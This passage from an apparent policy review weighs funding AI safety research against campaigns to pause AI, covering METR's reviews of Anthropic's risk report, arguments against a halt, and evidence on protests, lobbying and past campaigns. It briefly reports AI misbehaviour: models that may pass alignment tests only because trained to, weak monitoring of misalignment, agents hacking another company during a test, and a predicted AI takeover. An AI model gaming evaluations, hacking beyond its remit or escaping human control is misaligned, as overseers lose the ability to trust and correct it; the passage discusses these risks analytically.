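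Greenblatt's table also supports campaigning. Even Plan B would give researchers more time than the best-placed company could by using up its lead, so a small chance of getting a government to act could be worth as much as a useful improvement to Plan D. Greenblatt's advice is right only if campaigners have little hope of creating the political will for government action, which they dispute.

### What METR found at Anthropic

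In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, published a review that both sides can use. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

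*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considers it very unlikely that one of the models is severely misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing. But if one were, the company would be no more than "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, according to its own *Risk Report* (2026).

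People who fund safety research can argue that AI models' limited capabilities won't protect anyone for long, because companies are working hard to remove those limits. Researchers therefore urgently need to develop safeguards that work on stronger models. Campaigners can answer that even at Anthropic, which is known for its safety work, the main protection is that the models aren't capable enough to do serious damage. A pause would preserve that protection directly.

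The review supports the campaigners' case for urgency, because it gives little reason to think safeguards will be ready before the next big increase in capability. It is less helpful for deciding where to give money. Some evidence that Anthropic withheld from its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can afford to fix that itself, but nobody has a good method for ruling out misalignment, and donors can pay independent researchers to look for one.

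METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review in November, on the risk from AI that automates AI research. It again agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If they had, limited capabilities may not keep the risk low for much longer.

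### Whether anyone can check the results

Other researchers can usually repeat a safety experiment. A campaign is harder to assess because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. ControlAI can count its signatories, for example, but it can't see how 2026 would have gone without them. Donors who want to learn from their grants therefore have some reason to prefer research.

A successful experiment doesn't show how much safer the world has become. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove.

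She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Competing companies could then copy each other's safety practices, which they find very hard to share in private. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster AI could join the debate, and readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Six weeks after her essay, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

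Research is easier to check than a campaign, but it is not much easier to tell whether it has made a catastrophe less likely. Counting papers or signatures doesn't show whether either has reduced the risk. Better ways to measure risk would make research easier still to check relative to campaigns, so measurement is a particularly good thing to fund. A common theme at a July meeting of nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety groups was that AI safety needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*). Researchers can develop the measurements, but they need governments to enforce the standards.

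### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable, or at least easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, a standard alignment method, also helped turn language models into popular products. A commenter on *Should safety researchers quit frontier labs* considers such side effects the main problem with safety research. The commenter exempts work such as agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, but admits that such work is hard to justify by short-term results.

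Two commenters on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argued about the same trade-off. One thought that researchers should do anything that might advance alignment, because many people who see no danger will keep improving AI anyway, and a safety researcher who holds back would hardly slow them down. The other agreed about most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, but not about automating AI research, which could easily improve capabilities more than safety.

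The defence seems right for interpretability. But companies already have a commercial reason to pay for research that makes their models more reliable and useful, so a grant for such work may just replace company money. Donors will usually add more by funding research that no company would want to pay for, such as tests that might block a profitable release.

### People, access and money

Good researchers are not necessarily good campaigners. One technical researcher, commenting on PauseAI's appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, apologised for suggesting an idea without acting on it and explained that they did "not mix well with the neurotypicals". It would be foolish to push this researcher into lobbying, especially as a PauseAI campaigner replied that the group's meetings with politicians "could not work" without technical research to point to.

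Most of PauseAI's volunteers can't be expected to do alignment research. Da Rui and Fournes mention volunteers who work in law and risk management, and a lawyer who spends her weekends organising marches isn't giving up machine learning research to do it. Campaigns and safety research compete for a much smaller group, the people who can start organisations. EA Funds says good founders are hard to find, and someone who can build a national campaign from nothing could perhaps build a research organisation too.

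Campaigns can take money from safety research when the two share donors. PauseAI addressed its appeal to people who already care about AI safety, so some of its donors would otherwise have given to research. It says that even a well-funded movement would cost a tiny fraction of what the field spends, which would limit the loss but not remove it. Unions and general campaign groups mostly raise money from people who would never have funded safety research, so their campaigns take almost nothing from it.

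Some researchers also fear that if they are linked with campaigners, they will lose access to AI companies, which control the models and much of the computing power they need. Governments might stop listening to them as well. The evidence from 2026 is mildly reassuring. ControlAI has briefed the British Prime Minister's office while seeking a ban on superintelligence. METR published a critical review of Anthropic in October and a study based on far greater access two weeks later, although METR and Anthropic had probably agreed on that access before the review appeared. But METR criticised Anthropic's evidence without asking the government to shut down the company's research, and ControlAI doesn't need access to anyone's models. An organisation that campaigned for a ban while relying on companies for its research could well lose its access.

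Researchers who rely on a company for access also have a reason to soften their criticism, because they may need its permission to publish or its cooperation next year. Campaigners who don't depend on the companies can cite METR's findings and demand much more than METR could.

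## The case against slowing AI

Most campaigners and safety researchers want more time before anyone builds superintelligence, but disagree about how to get it. Their opponents argue that delay causes deaths, that a halt could make AI more dangerous once work resumed, that enforcing a halt would give governments too much power, or that the danger doesn't justify slowing down. Few people can consistently hold all four views. For example, someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon can't also claim that delaying it by a year would cause millions of deaths.

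### What a year's delay would cost

Google's "AI co-scientist" is a team of AI agents that propose hypotheses and rank them in tournaments. Gottweis and colleagues used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of its suggestions inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. Suppose such a drug, if it worked in patients, would eventually save 10,000 lives a year. Finding it a year later would mean about 10,000 more deaths, multiplied by the chance that it works. Opponents of a pause would make the same calculation for every treatment that better AI might discover.

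The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day. The average person has about 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

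That comparison is between now and never. To judge a delay, Bostrom weighs the deaths that occur during it against the fall in risk as safety research advances. His timing models assume that one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year. By a rough version of his calculation, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 18%. But the actual death rate is under 0.8%, or 62 million people a year, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At that rate, the risk would only have to fall to about 19.4%. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the delay is easily worthwhile at either death rate.

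Bostrom's results also support a pause more than his surgery analogy suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers would learn fastest with the real system to study. Launching early makes more sense if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. So the dispute over the harm from delay depends on how much a year of research lowers the risk, which nobody can yet measure.

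All of this counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he would not "all-things-considered endorse" the narrower view. His models also imply that old, sick and poor people should want superintelligence sooner than everyone else. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

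How much a halt would sacrifice also depends on what it forbids. Existing models produced the leukaemia candidates, and most campaigners would leave existing models in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if nobody built a better model. Better chips account for a factor of 1.5 a year and better algorithms for the rest. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research on better algorithms, so under it the same work would still cost nearly $90 million after six years. A pause on training larger models would therefore sacrifice much less than MIRI's treaty.

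Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that most short-term progress is driven by investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a collapse in funding from which the field might struggle to recover. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people won't forget about a technology this valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire you are in for fear of never getting warm again. Precedent is mixed. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but bans on human cloning have lasted. AI is much more profitable than cloning, which favours Grace's view.

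### How a halt could backfire

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She wrote that alignment depends on feedback, in which researchers see a model misbehave, correct it and check the result. A pause, she argued, would limit them to models no better than GPT-4, "which we can already align pretty well". She considered the years before 2020 an accidental pause, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and produced a lot of theory but little that was useful.

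She also expected a pause to cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended (the "overhang" argument). Most proposals in 2023 would have stopped training but not chip development. If chips doubled in performance per dollar every two and a half years, they would be 16 times better after ten years, and developers could use all of that improvement at once. Researchers would then have little time to notice and fix problems, and they couldn't rely on the previous generation of AI systems to help.

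Belrose's figure accounts only for better chips, but companies have also been spending more on hardware each year and finding more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplying these factors gives a rough estimate of the overhang.

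| What continues during the halt | Increase in effective computing power after one year | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better chips, rising investment and better algorithms | 11 times | 1,400 times |
| Better chips and rising investment | 4 times | 53 times |
| Better chips only | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |

Without a halt, AI companies would have gained the same computing power gradually. The harm comes from gaining it all at once, so a government could avoid much of it by lifting the limits in stages. Belrose doubted that real governments would be so careful. The overhang argument also conflicts with wolajacy's, because if a pause frightened investors away, companies would buy far fewer chips and the overhang would be much smaller. A long, badly designed halt might do either kind of damage, but it could hardly do both in full.

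Belrose's third objection is that a pause would push research towards less careful people. Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers would join companies in countries that hadn't paused, and those countries' governments would encourage them. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, includes a similar argument about companies. Those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would mainly hurt them.

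In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that many safety measures make the world more fragile because they work fully until they fail all at once. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen them as models improve. A halt that held for ten years and then collapsed would leave people with no practice in building such defences.

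Events since 2023 support Belrose on one point, that some important safety findings required frontier models. For example, OpenAI had to build agents capable of hacking another company before it could learn that they would do so during a test. Campaigners can fairly reply that the companies had just created some of the dangers they discovered. If everyone had stopped at GPT-4, the world would know less about such agents, but none would exist. Belrose's objection is also weaker now that researchers have stronger models to study.

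Belrose's assumption that AI would advance gradually without a pause looks weaker. She cited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to support it. By November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calling for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an account of his talks. If AI is about to speed up AI research, the sudden jump Belrose feared could come from not pausing. Which of them is right depends on whether progress at the leading companies stays steady as AI takes over more of the research.

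The claims about overhang and development moving abroad are untested because no government has imposed a halt. Bostrom suggests that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, they will lose credibility and later warnings will carry less weight. This has been partly tested. AI companies ignored the 2023 letter, yet its organisers attracted more signatures in 2025, and by 2026 the heads of the biggest companies were endorsing a slower pace.

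Opponents in late 2026 mostly attacked a different proposal, that one cautious company should stop alone and hope to alert the public. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, shares Anthropic's worry that less careful rivals would catch up, and adds that a company needs a lead before it can take expensive precautions. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could resume training if nobody followed, and meanwhile move its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. The company would then lose only the part of its lead that it spent waiting. Whether Irving's plan is worth that loss depends on whether any competitor would follow, and so far no company has stopped for long enough to find out.

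### The power needed to enforce it

Belrose objects even to a perfect pause, because she thinks a world authority strong enough to enforce one would create too great a risk of permanent global tyranny. In May 2026 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed argument about governments in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can watch, because AI methods are widely known and rivals match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, a government would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then license new releases, and perhaps limit researchers' travel.

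Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption. Fearing that it would help criminals, the government controlled exports, proposed giving itself secret access to encrypted data and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could, for example, pay for security testing of hospitals and power grids and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help whether or not the threat came from AI.

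The argument for resilience is strongest against attempts to keep existing capabilities away from criminals. Campaigners mainly want to stop companies from building new systems, which require huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers. Inspectors could enforce this by monitoring a few dozen large data centres, without monitoring everybody. Resilience also helps less with loss of control, because it relies on people learning from failures, as they can when a power grid fails, and they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone.

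Both sides usually understate how much the length of a halt affects its enforcement. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor clusters of chips worth about $250,000. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by half each year, the same computing power would cost about $110,000 after two years, still far beyond a household budget, and about $4,300 after ten. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary homes and offices or control chip production. Enforcing a two-year pause could look like financial regulation, but a halt lasting decades, which MIRI's plan allows for, would need much more intrusive powers. How intrusive would depend on how few chips it takes to train a dangerous model.

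Bostrom adds that a pause might include an exemption for national security. AI work could then move from companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. Licensing could also protect the few companies able to afford it.

The best reply is that racing concentrates power too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that advocates of the race want their country to win because they think the first to build human-level AI could dominate everyone else. An uncontrolled race could therefore end with one government or company in charge. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 combines slower research with measures to spread power across companies and countries (Axios' *First look* (2026)). A halt without such measures, or with a broad military exemption, would deserve much of the criticism.

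### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are also the most influential sceptics of the danger. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They compare AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution, but call it "normal" because they expect people to take decades to build products around it and reorganise their work, which leaves time to adapt. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal, because its harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

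Narayanan restated the view twice in 2026, each time leaving an important exception. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, and said he wasn't very worried about that possibility. In September, responding to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was doing, he pointed out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, with companies giving AI every task they can specify and people doing the work in between that nobody can write down.

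He wants to preserve that human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. If AI built its successors without people, the bottleneck would disappear, and he thinks regulating that process would be better than limiting computing power or banning superintelligence. So the best-known critic of drastic intervention is open to regulating what Aguirre, on the campaigners' side, wants to halt. They disagree about how close that process is and how much else to restrict.

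METR's November study is the best available evidence on how close recursive self-improvement is. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), himself a sceptic, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' progress without that help. Salvaggio points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the timing of Anthropic's redactions, just before it sold shares.

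A doubling is larger than Narayanan's software precedent would suggest, but it isn't an intelligence explosion. The next few measurements should be more informative than this one, because Narayanan expects the speed-up to level off as AI takes over more tasks and people become the bottleneck, while Christiano expects it to keep growing. Events could also refute Decker, who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years.

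Neither sceptics nor campaigners need certainty to justify their position on a halt. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, warns against dismissing the prospect of imminent superintelligence, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Even a modest chance that they are right would justify preparing for a pause, but it would take a higher chance to justify an immediate, worldwide one.

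### Who makes these arguments

Kapoor and Narayanan are academics, not industry lobbyists. They are turning their essay into a book, so their reputations depend on its thesis, much as those of MIRI's leaders depend on theirs. Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla, which promotes open-source software. Restrictions on downloadable models would hit that kind of software hardest. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post and used it to advertise jobs, though he promises that his views are independent. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has published the view that AI can be steered, but that military and economic incentives make it impossible to stop.

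AI companies and their investors have the largest financial stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted training data, which have nothing to do with whether America's models are safe. The industry also spends heavily on elections. But several of its leaders have asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a company that is ahead may gain from rules that stop all companies from advancing. Campaigners have a weaker financial motive, though groups that depend on donations from frightened people have a reason to keep them frightened. The sick and the old have the most direct interest in faster progress, and Bostrom is one of the few writers in this debate to ask how a delay would harm them.

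## Whether campaigns change policy: evidence from other causes

Someone who wants AI slowed could still refuse to fund a campaign for it because they think campaigns rarely change anything. Researchers have tested whether campaigns for other causes work. They know most about the effects on elections and least about the effects on treaties, which AI campaigners want most.

### What protests do to votes

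The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, addressed this problem by using the weather. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in 542 American counties, and rain kept people at home in some of them. After accounting for how often it rains in each place in April, the economists could treat rain on that day as chance and compare wet and dry counties across a sample of 2,758.

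In the House elections of November 2010, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Each extra protester brought in roughly 12 Republican votes if rain affected the result only by reducing attendance, but it may also have reduced press coverage. Representatives from dry districts took the conservative side on about one more of the 24 congressional votes that a conservative group scored in 2010, and Democrats in those districts were 9 percentage points more likely to retire.

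The rallies seem to have worked mainly by building local groups. A year later, counties where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13% more Tea Party organisers than counties where it rained, and roughly twice as many people at the next round of rallies. This is good evidence for PauseAI's belief that a march is worth holding for the organisers it recruits.

The Tea Party had two advantages that PauseAI lacks, though. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, equivalent to about 100,000 to 180,000 in a country of Britain's size, while PauseAI's largest rally drew around 1,000. Tea Party supporters also had a major party to vote for, whereas a PauseAI supporter may find that neither main candidate wants a pause.

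Later research is mixed. Dickens, in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five natural experiments and pooled the two with comparable figures, on the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March. When an extra 1% of the population protested, the protesters' side gained about 12 points of vote share. Adding hypothetical unpublished studies that had found no effect cut the estimate to about 6 points and made it statistically insignificant. Dickens also excluded a favourable study of the Black Lives Matter protests, because rain in the weeks before the protests predicted the 2020 vote almost as well as rain during them. This strictness is reassuring because he had donated to PauseAI US and wanted protests to work. He is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, but all five experiments covered large, nationwide American protests.

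Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022. The protests produced a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else. The exception was the wave after the police killing of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democrats and legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests which break the rules achieve more than orderly ones, but a single exception is weak evidence for this, especially since those protests were also unusually large. Their results are compatible with the Tea Party study, because an exceptional wave can change an election even if the typical one has little effect. The typical wave is a better guide to what a donor can expect from funding protests.

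### Violence and radical flanks

Omar Wasow, a political scientist, compared similar American counties that were and weren't within 100 miles of Black-led protests in the 1960s. Mostly white counties moved about 1.6 points towards the Democrats, the party more favourable to civil rights, if they were near non-violent protests, and 2 to 5 points away if they were near violent ones. Wasow also used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination to estimate that violent protests reduced the Democratic candidate's vote share by at least 5 points in overwhelmingly white counties that November.

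The finding on violence is the stronger of the two because, as Dickens points out, nothing like rainfall randomised the non-violent protests, which may have happened where opinion was already changing. Ryan Enos, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, warns against applying either result directly to the present, since the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and came near a peak of racial tension. Peaceful protest can also backfire where the cause is unpopular. The non-violent Poor People's Campaign of 1968 had no discernible average effect on the next two congressional elections, but it was associated with fewer Democratic votes in the South.

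A movement's most extreme groups can also change how people see its moderates, for better or worse. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group in the same movement that used tactics such as destroying property. The moderate group was the same in every version, but it looked more reasonable by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not increase support for the moderates.

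Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022, and support for the much milder Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The UN climate summit, held at the same time, may have contributed. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites research in which disruptive protest did not reduce concern about the climate in any part of the population. The fund pays for such protest, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

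This is consistent with Wasow's findings, because a riot can improve a moderate group's image and still push voters toward a party that opposes the group's goals. A flank effect also requires that the public can tell the groups apart, and probably few people could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI.

Harrison (2023), in *Go Mobilize*, identifies another drawback of disruptive protest, one specific to AI. Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had no allies inside Monsanto, the biggest seed company, but many employees of AI companies share the fears of AI campaigners. Disruption at those companies' offices could put off these employees, whose support is worth having. Harrison also expects sabotage of the chip supply to fail, because it would drive away potential supporters and invite a crackdown that the public would accept.

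### Letters, briefings and donations

Two randomised experiments suggest that messages from voters have surprisingly large effects on legislators. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which state legislators would get emails, about three each, from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill. Support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among those who were emailed, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes a second experiment, in which phone calls increased Michigan legislators' support for a bill by about 12 points. Legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and those who got 65 were no more likely to support the bill than those who got 22, so calls beyond the first 22 may add little.

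Campaigners can't expect three emails to move a member of Congress. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, while members of Congress were each getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages, with a plausible range from 0.8 million to 17 million. ControlAI's supporters sent 195,000 messages through it to politicians in several countries, often with no bill to mention. Even if all of those messages had gone to Congress about a single bill, the central estimate implies about a 9% chance of changing the result.

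Briefings have done worse than letters in experiments. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first of their four experiments, a disabled veteran briefed legislators in person on randomly chosen bills to help veterans, while a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information.

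| Who briefed the legislator | Share of bills co-sponsored |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The lobbyist | 13.5% |
| The legislative staffer | 26.7% |

The staffer's success was partly due to which bills happened to come up, and adjusting for that reduces the effect to about 4 points. The lobbyist had no detectable effect. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed around 200 legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support, and again the information made no difference. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can persuade legislators, but that they are wary of it from lobbyists.

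ControlAI also relies on briefing politicians. Nearly half of the unconvinced politicians it met signed its statement, but the experiments cast doubt on whether briefings will get them to back legislation. However, the experiments tested only one or two contacts with each legislator, and lobbyists generally think their influence comes from relationships built over years. ControlAI might also do better by persuading parliamentary staff, who could then brief politicians as insiders.

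Political donations help people get meetings with officials. Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the visitors were described as donors, although none of the visitors was famous or especially rich. The experiment measured access to officials and did not test whether donations changed votes. It suggests that AI campaigners could get more meetings by sending supporters who give to politicians, and that the AI industry, which gives far more, will get better meetings.

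Even groups with good access usually fail to change the law. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Policy on about six in ten was the same at the end as at the start. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Spending didn't predict which side won, perhaps because rich groups opposed each other or had poorer allies. But Harrison cites research in which American corporations succeeded in 89% of their lobbying efforts and citizens' groups in 40%, while in Europe both succeeded about 60% of the time. These results may be consistent, because corporations often defend existing policy, which tends to survive regardless of who funds the opposition.

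Existing policy lets companies build more capable AI, so campaigners have to change policy, which is harder than defending it. If they ever got a strong law, the difficulty of changing policy would help them keep it.

### Four campaigns compared

An experiment can show that emails change votes on a smoking bill, but it can't show whether anyone can stop a profitable technology. The only evidence on that question comes from case histories, and nobody knows how those would have gone without the campaign. Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a companion study, estimates that protests made Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. The estimate is subjective, but it is a useful reason not to give protesters all the credit when they get what they wanted.

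| Campaign | Who changed position | What they used | Time taken | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GM crops in Europe | Supermarkets and several national governments | National bans, then a block on EU approvals | About 3 years from the first big news stories | Few GM crops grown in Europe, many in America |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs and the main party leaders | An act of Parliament | 3.5 years | Legal targets survived several governments, but one party now wants repeal |
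| Landmine treaty | Over 120 governments, led by Canada | A treaty negotiated without the great powers | 5 years to signature | Five countries bordering Russia left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Nuclear freeze | Voters and the US House of Representatives | A non-binding resolution | 3 years to the House vote | No freeze; a treaty to destroy some missiles in 1987 |

### GM crops

Harrison chose GM crops because companies expected huge profits from them and because no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Harrison based the history on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians, and discloses having taken part in AI protests.

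Activists had questioned GM technology since the 1980s with very little success. Then, within a year, Europeans read about mad cow disease, the first shipments of GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, although neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. National governments began banning crops that the EU had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to stop approvals across the EU.

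Harrison found no anti-GM rallies of tens of thousands of people in this period. Small stunts got plenty of coverage, and activists destroyed crops in test fields, which made trials more expensive. This evidence weakens the case for a mass movement, but it supports PauseAI's belief in preparing for sudden events. The events did not have to be warning shots. Harrison thinks mass redundancies or a strike by safety researchers could do for AI what Dolly did for GM crops.

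The method used against GM crops is harder to copy for AI. A European government could keep GM crops out of its own fields without anyone else's agreement, and its voters gave up little, because GM food was only slightly cheaper. If Austria banned the training of frontier AI, companies in California could still train it. AI companies also don't depend on a few supermarkets to sell their products. Harrison doubted that boycotts would work, because these companies weren't training models for short-term profit. They now have more customers and shareholders to worry about, but those customers would also lose more from a pause.

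The financial gap between the AI industry and the biotechnology industry of the 1990s has grown greatly since Harrison wrote. Worldwide sales of GM seeds were $2.3 billion in 1999. In 2023 Harrison could argue that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s had been at least as strong as the AI lobby, and put Anthropic's value at around $5 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic raised 16 times that amount in a single share offering.

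European campaigners also never stopped the technology itself. By 2018 American farmers were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. That was a success for Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food, but an equivalent result for AI would be a complete failure for people who think that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Even Europe is loosening its restrictions. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited crops from the GM rules.

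### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer. The British government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. According to lgonza and a co-author, it was the world's first binding national climate law.

The campaigners' letters and signatures mattered partly because the parties were competing over the environment. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was using the issue to show that his party had changed, and called for a climate bill in 2006. Labour ministers then risked looking less green than the opposition. The Act made targets legally binding and set up an independent committee to report on the government's progress, so any failure to meet them would be public. It has lasted through several changes of prime minister, though the Conservatives promised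 in October 2025 to repeal it.

The Big Ask is the most encouraging precedent for ControlAI because it shows that a well-run campaign can get a binding law through Parliament in under four years. But the Act's main target was for 2050. No company had to stop doing anything in 2008, and the politicians who voted for it knew that most of the burden would fall on their successors. A pause would immediately restrict a few powerful companies. The Big Ask is a better model for more modest demands, such as licensing or legal powers to slow AI later, because ministers could agree to those without closing anything down.

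### The landmine treaty

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They worked with the Red Cross, doctors and people who had lost limbs, and persuaded the governments of some small and medium-sized countries that the mines' harm to civilians far outweighed their military value. The UN disarmament talks required consensus, so any country could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a treaty. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it.

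PauseAI is right that the landmine treaty shows what a middle-sized country can do. Canada set the deadline and the terms, and countries didn't have to wait for the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. The treaty is useful without them because every country that stops laying mines protects its own farmers and children, whatever the Russian army does. An AI treaty without the United States and China, however, would give its members little protection.

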